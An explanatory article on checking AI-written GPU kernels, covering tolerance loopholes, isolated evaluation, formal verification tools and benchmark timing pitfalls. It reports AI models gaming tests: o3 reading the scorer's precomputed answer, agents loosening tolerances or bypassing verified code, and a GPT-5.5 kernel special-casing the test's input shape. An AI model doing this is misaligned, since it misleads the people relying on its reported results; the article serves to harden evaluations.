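Sakana responded with a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, introduced in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A kernel has to pass with different input sizes, different starting weights and several random seeds, and both tolerances are 0.00001. The team also looked for faulty tasks in KernelBench, and excluding them reduced the average speedup of its new system from 3.13 times to 1.49 times. Many of the excluded tasks just had a slow reference,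 so the drop doesn't measure how many kernels were wrong.

One task is faulty because its result doesn't depend on its input. It includes a softmax over a single number, which always gives 1, so the steps after it always produce the same output. A kernel with 1 hard-coded in place of the softmax scored a speedup of more than 120 times. Comparing outputs can't detect the problem because the kernel's answer is correct for every input.

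Lange and colleagues also use language models to screen candidates before they reach the GPU. After tuning, the model that looks for numerical errors was right 73% of the time on a set of 30 kernels, half of them correct, where guessing would score 50%. Screening saves time on faulty candidates. For operations that compute a layer's output, the share of valid kernels among those that reached the GPU rose from 55–70% to 80–85%. Screening is still far too unreliable to replace the comparison with a reference.

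### A kernel that returns only zeros

A fixed absolute tolerance fails when the correct outputs are smaller than the tolerance itself. Agarwal and colleagues reported in September 2026 that a kernel returning only zeros passes four of the first 60 KernelBench tasks. One of these is a softmax over rows of 393,216 numbers. Each row sums to 1, so the average entry is about 0.0000025, and the largest entry in the test was 0.00000402. For that entry, the 32-bit test compares these two quantities:

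error: |0 − 0.00000402| = 0.00000402

allowed: 0.0001 + 0.0001 × 0.00000402 ≈ 0.0001

The error is about 25 times smaller than the limit, even though the kernel has done none of the work. The other three tasks have larger outputs, and two of them are vulnerable only at the 16-bit tolerance:

| Task | Largest correct output | Zeros pass at 0.0001 | Zeros pass at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.000004 | Yes | Yes |
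| Frobenius norm | 0.00004 | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum | 0.0036 | No | Yes |
| L2 norm | 0.0068 | No | Yes |

Two kernels in the researchers' own results had passed the 16-bit softmax test this way. One split each row into 384 chunks and applied softmax to each separately, so its rows summed to 384 instead of 1. Its entries averaged about 0.001, hundreds of times too large but still within the tolerance. For two days, the researchers considered it their best result. The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and had a measured speedup of 283 times. They investigated it only because that speed was physically impossible.

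Agarwal and colleagues call this an exploit, but language models had simply written incorrect code that passed the test. No search had rewarded these kernels for passing. A search that used the same test would have kept both kernels and built on them.

The weakness was already partly known. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had removed 43 KernelBench tasks in early 2025, some because their outputs were too close to zero, and Lange and colleagues flagged the softmax task later that year. KernelBench's maintainers fixed many tasks. They also enlarged many so that they would run long enough to time, which may have made the softmax task worse, because longer softmax rows have smaller entries.

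Tightening the tolerance doesn't work in general, because a limit small enough to protect this softmax would reject good kernels for tasks with larger outputs. Even robust-kbench's limit of 0.00001 is larger than every correct entry in the softmax. Agarwal and colleagues instead measure the error relative to the size of the whole output. They divide the square root of the summed squared errors by the square root of the summed squares of the correct values, and require a result below 0.02. A kernel that returns all zeros scores exactly 1, so it fails. They also require the largest single error to be less than 5% of the largest correct value.

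These relative tests can still miss errors in small entries. Suppose a softmax row has one entry of 0.9 and 1,000 entries of 0.0001. A kernel that returned the large entry correctly and set the rest to zero would score about 0.0035 on the first test and 0.0001 on the second, and pass both. For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues also check what fraction of the output the kernel has filled in and whether each row sums to 1. Either check would catch this kernel, whose row sums to 0.9. The row sum isn't enough alone, because a kernel could pass it without reading the input by setting each of a row's n entries to 1/n.

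### Keeping the answer out of reach

Better inputs and tolerances don't help if the candidate can read the correct answer. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 model had to write a fast kernel. o3's code searched the running Python program for the correct answer, which the scoring code had already calculated, and returned it.

Hiding the test inputs stops a candidate from storing the answers to known test cases, but not from looking for the reference answer after the inputs arrive. To stop both, the evaluator can run the candidate in a separate process that receives only the inputs, and calculate the reference answer somewhere the candidate can't reach. Sarkar runs the reference in its own process, and Agarwal and colleagues rechecked every claimed speedup in an isolated process.

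Zang and colleagues add a test of whether the kernel produces the program's output. They run the submitted program normally and save its output, then replace the kernel with a function that does nothing and run the program again. If the output is identical, something other than the kernel must have produced it. The second run needs clean memory, because results left over from the first could make a working kernel appear to do nothing. Together with a scan of the source code and, on Nvidia chips, a log of what the hardware ran, this check blocked 13 submissions when each model had one attempt per task and 30 when it had five. Many of these called an existing library instead, which breaks the benchmark's rules but may well give the right answer.

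Running the same kernel repeatedly on the same input can reveal a different kind of fault. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel, written by the company's own AI agent, that combined a matrix multiplication with a softmax and appeared to run 104 times faster than PyTorch. The kernel requested 65,792 bytes of a small, fast memory on an AMD chip that has 65,536. The software raised no error, and the kernel filled its output with garbage. The output still passed the comparison because the tolerance was 0.001, much larger than the correct entries, which were around 0.00006.

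Wafer noticed the problem because the speed was implausible. The garbage output depended on whatever was in memory, so it changed between runs, and the company now rejects any kernel whose outputs aren't bit-for-bit identical across runs. This check doesn't catch a kernel that is wrong in the same way every time, such as one that always returns zeros. It would also reject a correct kernel whose results vary slightly because it adds numbers in whatever order its parallel parts finish. To keep such a kernel, a team would have to allow small differences between runs.

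### Exact tests for encryption kernels

Kernels that work with integers avoid most of the trouble with tolerances. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, provided the numbers fit the format, so a test can require exact equality.

In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to speed up kernels of this kind on Google's chips. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, but it is very slow. The researchers worked on two encryption schemes, TFHE and CKKS. The central step of TFHE became 2.5 times as fast, and two CKKS operations became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast.

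For TFHE, the evaluator encrypts random inputs, runs the candidate on the encrypted data, decrypts the result, and compares it with the expected answer. The kernel applies small lookup tables to 3-bit numbers, and the evaluator tests every value in the tables. For CKKS, the evaluator uses a hidden set of encrypted inputs with known encrypted outputs. Because the inputs are fixed, a candidate with access to the set could store the answers, so secrecy matters more than it would with fresh random inputs.

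TFHE adds a little random noise to each encrypted value, and decryption rounds it away, so comparing decrypted results can miss an increase in noise. A candidate that increased the noise could pass a short test but fail in a longer calculation as the noise built up. Gorantala and colleagues recommend an additional test with many successive operations to catch decryption failures, though they propose it for searches that may change the scheme's settings.

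A programmer also reviews the winning code before adding it to the original library. Automatically proving that the old and new programs are equivalent could reduce this work, but Gorantala and colleagues call this an unsolved research problem.

AlphaEvolve's largest single gain in the TFHE code came from leaving some numbers in bfloat16 instead of converting them to 8-bit integers, as the original code did. This nearly halved the running time. The change is safe because the numbers are always between 0 and 255, and bfloat16 can represent every whole number up to 256 exactly, though it rounds 257 to 256. A reviewer has to look for this kind of dependence on the range of the numbers. If someone later changed the scheme's settings so that larger numbers could occur, the kernel could start giving wrong answers without any change to its own code.

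## Checking every possible input: exhaustive tests and formal proofs

A test on sample inputs can always miss an input that fails. AlphaDev's sorting routines have so few distinct cases that a computer can try them all. Kernels have far too many possible inputs for that, so researchers have begun to prove that a kernel matches its reference for every input. These proofs can catch errors that random tests would almost never reveal, but most of them treat the chip's arithmetic as exact, ignoring rounding errors.

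### Every ordering of three numbers

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a system that searches for short programs that sort a fixed number of items. AlphaDev is based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier system for playing board games. Each move adds one instruction to a program in assembly language, which spells out a processor's steps one at a time. The reward depends on whether the program sorts correctly and on how fast or short it is.

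These programs can copy a value, compare two values, or make a conditional move, which copies a value only if the last comparison had a particular result. They do no arithmetic on the values, so only the relative order of the inputs matters. For example, the inputs (2, 1, 3) and (50, −7, 1000) have the same relative order. Every comparison gives the same result for both, so the program copies values between the same positions, and if it sorts one input correctly, it also sorts the other.

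AlphaDev can therefore show that a candidate is correct by running it once on each possible ordering. Three items have 13 orderings. If all three differ, there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. If exactly two are equal, there are another 6, since there are three possible pairs and each can be smaller or larger than the remaining item. In the last ordering, all three are equal.

For *n* items, let *a*(*n*) be the number of orderings with ties included. Suppose *k* of the items tie for smallest. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose them, and the other *n* − *k* items have *a*(*n* − *k*) orderings among themselves. Adding up over every possible *k* gives:

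*a*(*n*) = Σₖ₌₁ⁿ C(*n*, *k*) × *a*(*n* − *k*), with *a*(0) = 1

The first few values are:

*a*(1) = 1

*a*(2) = 2×1 + 1×1 = 3

*a*(3) = 3×3 + 3×1 + 1×1 = 13

*a*(4) = 4×13 + 6×3 + 4×1 + 1×1 = 75

*a*(5) = 5×75 + 10×13 + 10×3 + 5×1 + 1×1 = 541

*a*(6) = 6×541 + 15×75 + 20×13 + 15×3 + 6×1 + 1×1 = 4,683

*a*(7) = 7×4,683 + 21×541 + 35×75 + 35×13 + 21×3 + 7×1 + 1×1 = 47,293

A computer can run 4,683 short tests in a fraction of a second, but AlphaDev has to repeat them for every program it scores. Mankowitz and colleagues report that the tests slowed training considerably at six items and became intractable beyond that. At that size, each extra item multiplies the number of tests by about ten.

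The test assumes that the values have a consistent order. Floating-point formats include a value, NaN ("not a number"), that is neither less than, equal to, nor greater than anything else, so it fits none of the 13 cases. C++ already requires programmers to sort only values that have a consistent order.

### A shortcut that needed its own proof

To go beyond six items, Mankowitz and colleagues turned to a shortcut for sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of steps that each put two values in order. According to the zero-one principle, a network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s also sorts every other sequence. This needs far fewer tests:

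| Items | Orderings with ties | Sequences of 0s and 1s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 8 |
| 4 | 75 | 16 |
| 5 | 541 | 32 |
| 6 | 4,683 | 64 |
| 7 | 47,293 | 128 |
| 8 | 545,835 | 256 |

The principle doesn't hold for AlphaDev's programs. The researchers give a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 sequences of four 0s and 1s but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. Working through its instructions by hand gives 2, 2, 3, 4, with the 1 lost and the 2 duplicated.

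The mistake comes from a conditional move that depends on the wrong comparison. The program has already found that 1 is the smallest of three of the numbers. It should then compare 1 with the remaining number, 2, to determine which goes first, but it compares 2 with 3 instead and keeps the 2 because it is smaller. With only 0s and 1s, this does no harm because the smaller of two unequal values is always 0, the lowest possible value.

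The solution was to restrict the search so that, roughly speaking, a conditional move may handle only values within the range of the two values just compared. The faulty program breaks this rule because 1 is not between 2 and 3. Mankowitz and colleagues prove that the zero-one principle holds for any program that obeys the rule, and that running a program on the 0s and 1s is enough to check a slightly stricter version of the rule.

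The restriction may rule out some of the best programs, but it let AlphaDev handle eight items with a similar amount of computing as for six. AlphaDev's programs were shorter than the best human programs by three instructions for six items, two for seven and one for eight.

### The instruction AlphaDev removed

AlphaDev's routine for sorting three items has 17 instructions, one fewer than the previous best. *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* (justine, 2023) explains that the missing instruction copied a value from one place to another.

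Call the three values *a*, *b* and *c*. The routine first swaps *b* and *c* if necessary, so that *b* ≤ *c*. It then compares *a* with *c*. The larger is the largest of all three, so it goes last. Call the smaller *t*. The smaller of the remaining two, *t* and *b*, has to go first.

The old routine copied *t* into the first position, then replaced it with *b* if *b* was no larger than *t*. AlphaDev's version skips the copy, so the first position still holds *a*. The omission would change the result only if *t* were less than *b* and *t* were not *a*. But if *t* is not *a*, it must be *c*, and *c* cannot be less than *b* because the routine has already put *b* and *c* in order.

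Without the initial swap, the shorter version is wrong. If it starts from 3, 2, 1, then *t* is 1, which is less than *b*. The first position still holds 3, and the result is 3, 2, 3.

DeepMind's published code contained only the steps after the swap. When justine translated it and ran it alone, it returned 2, 1, 3, which looked like a mistake. A comment in the LLVM version explained that two of the values must already be in order.

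The exhaustive test runs the complete routine, so AlphaDev could find the shortcut without anyone knowing why it worked, but people who reuse part of the routine need to understand why. LLVM's version for five items uses the shortened steps three times, each time after earlier steps have put the relevant pair in order. If a programmer rearranged those steps, the routine could start losing values, and a test on all 541 orderings would reveal the error.

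### Comparing formulas instead of numbers

Kernels do arithmetic on their inputs, so whether the output is right depends on the values of those inputs, not only their order. A computer can still try every input to a function of one 16-bit number, since there are only 65,536. Two 32-bit numbers have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, which would take around 585 years to test at a billion per second. A matrix multiplication often has millions of input numbers, far too many to test every combination.

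Random tests are especially weak against deliberate tricks. Martínez and Sorensen (2026) point out in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* that it would be easy to write a softmax kernel that works normally until its input contains certain hidden values, then runs other code. Random test inputs would almost certainly never contain those values.

Equivalence checking covers every possible input by treating the inputs as unknowns. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called Volta that runs both the candidate and the reference on symbols instead of numbers. Each program's output becomes a formula, and Volta checks whether the two formulas are equal.

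For a softmax of two numbers, a simple kernel's first output is:

exp(*x*₁) / (exp(*x*₁) + exp(*x*₂))

A more careful kernel first subtracts the larger input, *m*:

exp(*x*₁ − *m*) / (exp(*x*₁ − *m*) + exp(*x*₂ − *m*))

Multiplying the top and bottom of the second formula by exp(*m*) gives the first, so the kernels are equivalent. Volta does this kind of algebra automatically. Z3, an established general-purpose solver, failed to check the three FlashAttention kernels in the basic attention test, while Volta checked each in less than three minutes.

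Volta must also account for the thousands of threads that a GPU runs at once. A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory location without coordinating and at least one of them writes to it. The result may then depend on which thread gets there first. Programmers prevent races with barriers, where threads wait for one another. Volta runs the threads one at a time and records which locations each one uses between barriers. Driscoll and colleagues prove that if this run reveals no race or deadlock, every other order of running the threads gives the same result.

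Volta rejected the last three of seven kernels in a widely cited Nvidia tutorial. These relied on groups of threads staying in step without a barrier, which Nvidia no longer supports. Volta verified a convolution kernel that a language model had optimized over 13 rounds, along with three matrix multiplications by the coding agent Claude Code, and each took under a minute to verify.

To make this feasible, Volta requires the sizes, memory addresses and branches to be fixed in advance. This suits most matrix operations but excludes kernels whose steps depend on the data, such as those that pick out the largest values in a list. Volta also compares only the first block of threads in each kernel and assumes the others behave the same way.

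That assumption is risky at the edges of a matrix. The convolution's output is 302,500 columns wide, and its tiles are 128 wide, so the last tile in each row has only 36 columns. Volta didn't check the block that handles this last tile, where a mistake with leftover columns would occur. It could check the other blocks separately, but that would take more computing time.

### Proofs written by language models

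Volta produces its proofs automatically, but it handles only a limited class of kernels. Other systems have a language model write the proof and a separate program check it. The checker rejects incorrect proofs, so the model's mistakes can waste time but can't get a false statement accepted.

*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo et al., 2025) applies this approach to kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language for its GPUs. A language model adds notes to the kernel that state which memory locations each thread may use. VerCors, an existing verification program, then checks the notes against the code. A thread needs a permission of 1 to write to a location but only a fraction of that to read it. The permissions for a location can't add up to more than 1, so if one thread can write to it, no other thread can read or write to it.

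The researchers tested ProofWright on kernels that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for the 100 single-operation tasks in KernelBench's Level 1. It proved 74 of them free of data races and illegal memory accesses. Proofs for another 17 failed because VerCors was unstable, and trivial changes to the code could determine whether a proof succeeded.

It proved that the kernel computes the right function in only 14 cases. These were mostly simple functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, where each thread calculates one output by itself. The difference between 74 and 14 matters because a memory-safe kernel can still compute the wrong answer, for example by filling its output with zeros.

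One of the paper's examples is a race in a kernel that GPT-4.1 wrote and that had passed its tests. The kernel handles numbers in groups of four, and several blocks of threads can write the same leftover outputs. Nvidia's race detector found nothing. In the printed code, however, the blocks overlap only if each has one or two threads, and a few hundred is typical. Even then, the overlapping blocks would all write the same correct value. A proof has to cover such small blocks unless it explicitly excludes them, but the bug would probably never have affected anyone.

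Martínez and Sorensen have the model write its kernels in Kuiper, a language designed for verification, and a program then translates them into CUDA. Coding agents produced verified kernels for all 100 Level 1 tasks. ProofWright's total was 14, but it works on existing kernels, whereas the Kuiper kernels were written to be provable and used a library of verified parts that people helped design.

They are also slower than hand-tuned CUDA, which matters when the goal of the search is faster code. Kuiper can produce fast code, since its developers have used it to write verified matrix multiplications that compete with Nvidia's own library. But nobody has yet shown that agents can find fast kernels and prove them correct in Kuiper across a range of tasks.

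Early on, the agents also repeatedly tried to cheat by submitting programs that just called PyTorch, bypassed the verified kernel, or replaced the benchmark's test with one with a looser tolerance. The verifier couldn't detect this because it checks only the code it receives. Martínez and Sorensen banned these tricks in the agents' instructions, searched the code for commands that skip a proof, and had a person review each solution.

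*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) proves that finished kernels for Nvidia and AMD chips match a PyTorch reference. It uses a description of a GPU and its instructions written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A fixed program translates each kernel into this description, and LARK then checks it for races. A language model divides the kernel into segments, such as the body of a loop, and proves that each does the same work as the corresponding part of the reference. Without the segments, a proof would have to follow the kernel instruction by instruction. Lean checks both the division and the proofs.

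The researchers tested LARK on another benchmark, KernelCraft. GLM 5.3 verified 10 of the 12 single-operation kernels in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia chips, and nine in CUDA. Two weaker models verified only three in each language. Opus 5.5 verified all five of the harder kernels, which combine several operations, while GLM 5.3 verified one. Every failure occurred because the model reached its limit on attempts or spending before finishing the proof, so a failure doesn't mean that the kernel is wrong.

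These proofs take a lot of computation. GLM 5.3 read an average of about 315 million tokens, or pieces of text, for each single-operation kernel that it verified in PTX. No team would use that much computation on each of thousands of candidates. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest using ProofWright, which takes about three minutes per kernel, only on promising candidates that have already passed ordinary tests. Limiting proofs to those candidates makes even more sense for LARK.

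To test whether LARK would accept a broken kernel, Zhang and colleagues made 42 faulty versions of kernels it had verified, each with a single change such as a missing barrier or a wrong loop limit. LARK rejected all 42. It found an actual race in 10 of them, and its analysis showed that 18 computed a different function from the original. These findings are stronger evidence than the rejections alone, because a system that rejected every kernel would also have rejected these.

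### What people still have to trust

None of these systems removes the need for trust. Each proof depends on software that nobody has proved correct and on descriptions that people or language models wrote:

| System | What it proves | What it leaves out | What people must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | Both kernels compute the same formulas, without races or deadlocks | Rounding; all blocks of threads but the first | Volta's own code and its model of Nvidia's instructions |
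| ProofWright | No races or illegal memory accesses; for a few kernels, the right function | Rounding; the function that most kernels compute | VerCors, and a translation by a language model that the researchers check by hand |
| Kuiper | No races or illegal memory accesses, and the right function | The size of rounding errors in most tasks | The verifier, the translation into CUDA, the specifications, and a few unfinished proofs |
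| LARK | The right function, without races | Rounding; writes outside the memory set aside for the kernel | Lean, the GPU model, and a Lean version of the PyTorch reference |

All four also rely on the chip maker's compiler and hardware. This is still much better than trusting each new kernel, because people can examine the same few components once and use them for every proof.

The hardest part to get right is the specification, the statement that the proof is supposed to establish. In an example from the ProofWright paper, the language model correctly proved that ReLU can be written as (*x* + |*x*|)/2. The next step turns this formula into a condition for the CUDA kernel to meet, but in the paper both the condition and the kernel have lost the brackets and read *x* + |*x*|/2. For an input of 2, this gives 3 instead of 2. VerCors could still accept the kernel because the code matches the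 condition.

Chatterjee and colleagues checked these conditions by hand, so the brackets may be missing only from the printed version. They plan to replace the language model in this step with an ordinary program.

LARK has a similar weak point. A language model wrote the Lean version of the PyTorch reference, and the researchers tested that version against PyTorch but did not prove it correct. They also tested their model of each GPU instruction by comparing it with a real chip on random inputs. LARK therefore still depends on random tests, but it needs them only once per instruction or reference, not for every kernel.

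### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most of these proofs treat the numbers in a kernel as real numbers, with unlimited precision and no maximum size. Under this assumption, softmax gives the same result whether or not the kernel first subtracts the largest input. Volta would therefore pass a candidate that dropped the subtraction, even though that candidate overflows on large inputs.

ReLU has the same problem. The formula (*x* + |*x*|)/2 is correct for any real number, but in float16, an input of 40,000 makes the sum 80,000, which overflows to infinity. Volta also treats conversions between number formats as if they changed nothing, so a candidate could round its intermediate results to 16 bits to run faster and still pass verification.

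Leaving rounding out of a proof is reasonable. Driscoll and colleagues note that fast kernels almost never match the reference bit for bit, so a proof that required identical results would reject nearly all of them.

Proving a limit on the error would be more useful, but worst-case limits tend to be far too loose. Suppose a kernel adds *n* positive products one at a time in 32-bit arithmetic. The error can be up to about *n* × 2⁻²⁴ of the total. For 2²⁰ products (about a million), that is 1/16, or about 6%, and a tolerance that wide would let through many real bugs.

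Martínez and Sorensen found a sum of this length in a KernelBench task that multiplies a matrix by a vector. A simple, correct kernel differed from PyTorch by as much as 53.5 and failed the test. Rounding alone would hardly cause such a large error if the outputs were of order one, as they describe them. If the inputs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the outputs would be around 260,000 and the error about 0.02%, which is tiny compared with the worst case but still twice what the test allows.

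They then switched to Kahan summation, which tracks the digits lost to rounding, and the difference fell to about 0.03. Kuiper's specification for the task accepts both versions because it requires the output to approximate the correct real number but doesn't limit the error. A user who needs accurate results would have to test accuracy separately.

Kuiper does prove exact floating-point results for some simple operations, such as ReLU and finding the largest number in a row. The paper gives the number of these tasks as 14 in its text but marks 22 in its appendix. AlphaDev's routines involve no rounding because they only copy and compare numbers.

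For other kernels, it makes sense to combine a proof with a test. Zhang and colleagues run each kernel on a GPU and report the tolerance alongside the proof. The proof rules out mistakes such as missing barriers and skipped entries, so testing can focus on large values, long sums and low-precision formats, where rounding and overflow cause the most problems.

### Proofs and production kernels

LARK's researchers also tried it on ten existing kernels from the libraries of open-source projects, including vLLM and SGLang, which companies use to run language models. LARK verified nine of them. None of the kernels came from an AI search, and the researchers ran the checks themselves.

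They had to edit the code first. In nine of the ten kernels, at least one edit changed what the code does, for example by treating a 64-bit index as 32-bit. The proofs apply to the edited versions, so they are strong but not quite conclusive evidence about the originals.

The tenth kernel, a softmax from the project llm.c, has a data race in which one thread reads a neighbouring output while another may be writing it. The kernel discards the value it read, so the race never affects the result and comparing outputs could not reveal it. LARK rejects any kernel with a race, even a harmless one, because its proofs are valid only for kernels without races. Zhang and colleagues call the race a bug in their summary but later describe it as benign.

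It is less clear whether any company requires a proof before it uses an AI-discovered kernel. Driscoll and colleagues looked at several efforts to generate kernels with language models, including those at Nvidia, Standard Kernel and mako. Some use extensive tests, automatic code analysis or review by AI agents, but none offered a formal guarantee as of August 2026. Customers could still run their own proofs. The experts who reviewed AlphaEvolve's FlashAttention code may have used a proof tool, but Novikov and colleagues don't say.

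The tools would also need to support more of the features that fast kernels use. VerCors can't yet handle the special matrix instructions on Nvidia chips. Neither Volta nor LARK supports operations that move data in the background while the chip calculates, and many of the fastest recent kernels depend on these operations. All four systems are built for GPUs, so none could check the Gemini kernel that AlphaEvolve sped up on Google's TPUs.

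## Measuring whether the speedup is real

A kernel that passes every correctness check may still be no faster than the one it would replace. Careless timing or a slow baseline can make a kernel look several times faster than it is. Even a real speedup barely shortens the whole job if the kernel accounts for little of the running time.

### Timing a kernel

The main program hands a kernel to the GPU and carries on without waiting for it to finish. If the timing code reads the clock right after the handover, it measures only the handover. The code has to either wait for the GPU to finish (called synchronising) before reading the clock, or have the GPU record the time before and after the kernel. GPUs also accept work in separate queues, called streams. If the kernel runs in one stream and the code times another, the timer can stop before the kernel finishes. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence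 Lab lists this among the common ways that KernelBench submissions get false speedups.

The first few runs are often slow because the software is still compiling code or the chip hasn't reached its normal clock speed. Engineers discard these warm-up runs and then time many more. Agarwal and colleagues use five warm-up runs and 100 timed ones. They had earlier written a timing loop that paused between runs. The GPU lowered its clock speed during the pauses, which led them to withdraw a real result.

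Timings also depend on what is in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. If a test runs a kernel repeatedly on the same small matrix, the data may still be in the cache from the previous run. Inside a model, other kernels would probably have overwritten it. Clearing the cache before each run removes this advantage, but it can make the kernel look slower than it would be in a model, where one kernel often leaves its output in the cache for the next.

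Very short kernels are hard to time because starting a kernel takes a few microseconds no matter how little work it does. If starting takes 5 microseconds and a new kernel cuts the calculation from 10 microseconds to 5, the total falls from 15 to 10, so a 2× speedup in the calculation is measured as 1.5×. For this reason, Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged dozens of KernelBench tasks. The ReLU task, for example, then took 6.97 milliseconds instead of 0.013.

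Timing noise matters more in a search because the search picks the candidate with the fastest measurement. Suppose 1,000 candidates are equally fast and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 2%. The apparent winner will look about 6.5% faster than the rest. Timing it again removes most of this bias. When Agarwal and colleagues retimed their kernels, three claimed speedups didn't hold up.

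Engineers can also calculate the shortest time the hardware allows. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion. Nvidia's H100 GPU can do at most 990 trillion operations a second in bfloat16, so it needs at least 0.14 milliseconds. Moving the three matrices to and from memory takes at least 0.03 milliseconds, but this can happen during the arithmetic. A measured time below 0.14 milliseconds therefore means something is wrong. The check can't catch a kernel that skips work but still takes longer than this minimum.

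### Choosing the baseline

PyTorch normally runs each operation as a separate kernel, in what its users call eager mode. Its compiler, torch.compile, can merge several operations into one kernel, and libraries from chip makers and others contain kernels that experts have tuned by hand. Zhang and colleagues timed the Nvidia kernels they had verified with LARK against all three:

| Baseline | Average speedup | Kernels that were faster |
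|---|---|---|
| PyTorch in eager mode | 5.5× | 17 of 17 |
| torch.compile | 2.6× | 14 of 17 |
| Fastest library version | 1.46× | 11 of 14 |

For a company that already uses tuned libraries, only the last row is much help. The best baseline is whatever the company runs now. AlphaEvolve's tiling result meets this standard because Novikov and colleagues compared it with the expert-designed heuristic already in use.

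Zang and colleagues found a similar pattern across 210 operations. With Claude Opus 4.6, the coding agent Claude Code wrote correct kernels for 87% of them. On average, these ran at 1.02 times the speed of vLLM's kernels, 0.86 times that of PyTorch's, and 0.51 times that of cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix library. Each baseline was used for a different set of operations, so its strength may not be the only reason the results differ.

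The type of average matters too. If one kernel is ten times faster than its baseline and another is ten times slower, the ordinary average of their speedups, 10 and 0.1, is 5.05, which looks like a large gain. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1. On one set of KernelBench tasks, *LLM4LLM* (2026) reports an ordinary average of 22.2× and a geometric mean of 2.7× for the same kernels. The averages below are geometric means unless stated otherwise.

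### KernelBench-Verified

Changing one setting in the baseline can turn an apparent speedup into a slowdown. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models (GPT-5.5, three Claude models, two Gemini models and Kimi K2.6) on KernelBench's 250 problems. The problems are 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 complete networks. Each model wrote five kernels per problem, and the fastest correct one counted. All the kernels ran on Nvidia H200 GPUs.

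The researchers excluded three of the chains because their correct output is always zero. GPT-5.5 had identified this and returned zeros, which produced speedups of 34 to 235 times.

The researchers then changed the baseline. The standard test measures PyTorch's speed with matrix multiplication in full 32-bit precision. Recent Nvidia GPUs have Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers much faster. Tensor Cores can process 32-bit data after rounding it to TF32, a format with 11 significant binary digits instead of 24. One line of code turns on TF32 in PyTorch, and the researchers argue that practitioners routinely use it.

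They also made the correctness test stricter. The original inputs were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The hidden tests used these inputs and three copies of them, multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1, and a kernel had to pass on all four sets.

With both changes, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. The other models averaged between 0.47× and 0.80×. For GPT-5.5, the main cause depended on the type of problem:

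| Problems | Standard test | With one change | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.37× | 1.17× (hidden tests) | 0.90× |
| Chains of operations | 1.67× | 0.88× (TF32 baseline) | 0.85× |

TF32 speeds up only matrix multiplication and convolution, which dominate most of the chains. The hidden tests matter more for simple operations, where shortcuts are easier. On 21.2% of the problems, the new baseline alone cut the speedup of at least one of the seven models by half or more. The hidden tests alone exposed a faulty kernel on 11.6%, and both effects occurred on another 2.4%.

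The most extreme shortcut was GPT-5.5's kernel for ReLU. The original inputs contained no negative numbers for ReLU to replace with 0, so the correct output was the same as the input. The kernel checked whether the input had the exact shape used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged, for a speedup of 374×. It ran a proper ReLU for any other shape, so testing different shapes would not have exposed the shortcut, but multiplying the inputs by −1 did.

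Checking the claimed speedup against the hardware limit would also have exposed the error. An H200 needs at least 2.7 milliseconds to read and write that many numbers, so a genuine kernel could be 374 times faster than PyTorch only if PyTorch took at least a second.

The TF32 baseline is harder to judge. The researchers acknowledge that it penalises kernels that use Nvidia's library for matrix multiplication. Those kernels may have run in full precision while PyTorch ran in TF32. If so, part of the fall to 0.88× reflects a missing setting. In one chain, GPT-5.5's kernel ran at 0.21 times PyTorch's speed. The researchers say this is because merging the smaller operations saved little time compared with the time taken by matrix multiplication. That could explain a speedup close to 1, but it hardly explains a kernel that takes almost five times as long.

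A separate test in bfloat16, where PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default, is probably fairer. There, GPT-5.5's average speedup was 0.90× on single operations, 1.63× on chains and 1.12× on complete networks, though it solved only 84.5% of the chains correctly, compared with 99% before.

The kernels can still be useful when their average speedup is below 1. Even against the TF32 baseline, GPT-5.5's kernels were faster than PyTorch on 53% of the problems, and a team could use those kernels and keep PyTorch for the rest.

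Averaging only over correct kernels can instead overstate the speedup. When the researchers tightened the correctness tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's average speedup on single operations rose from 0.90× to 1.25×, although no kernel had become faster. The average rose because the stricter test rejected many slow kernels, which also reduced the share of problems solved from 99% to 83%.

A faster kernel can also use more memory. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% had higher peak memory use than PyTorch. An engineer who looks only at the timing might not notice until a large model runs out of memory.

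Finally, the researchers audited the 453 kernels that passed the hidden tests and still beat PyTorch. Two language models read the code, and both flagged six kernels. A manual review judged two legitimate and four hacks. One of the four computes a running product along each row and stops when the product reaches zero. Stopping there is correct for finite inputs, because zero times any finite number is zero. But the kernel's 4.3× speedup depends on inputs whose product reaches zero early, so it might disappear on other data.

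More than four kernels may be wrong. Another eight were flagged by only one of the two models. The paper describes these eight as incorrect simplifications that stayed within the tolerance, and the audit counts them as neither hacks nor legitimate kernels.

### Search agents and newer models

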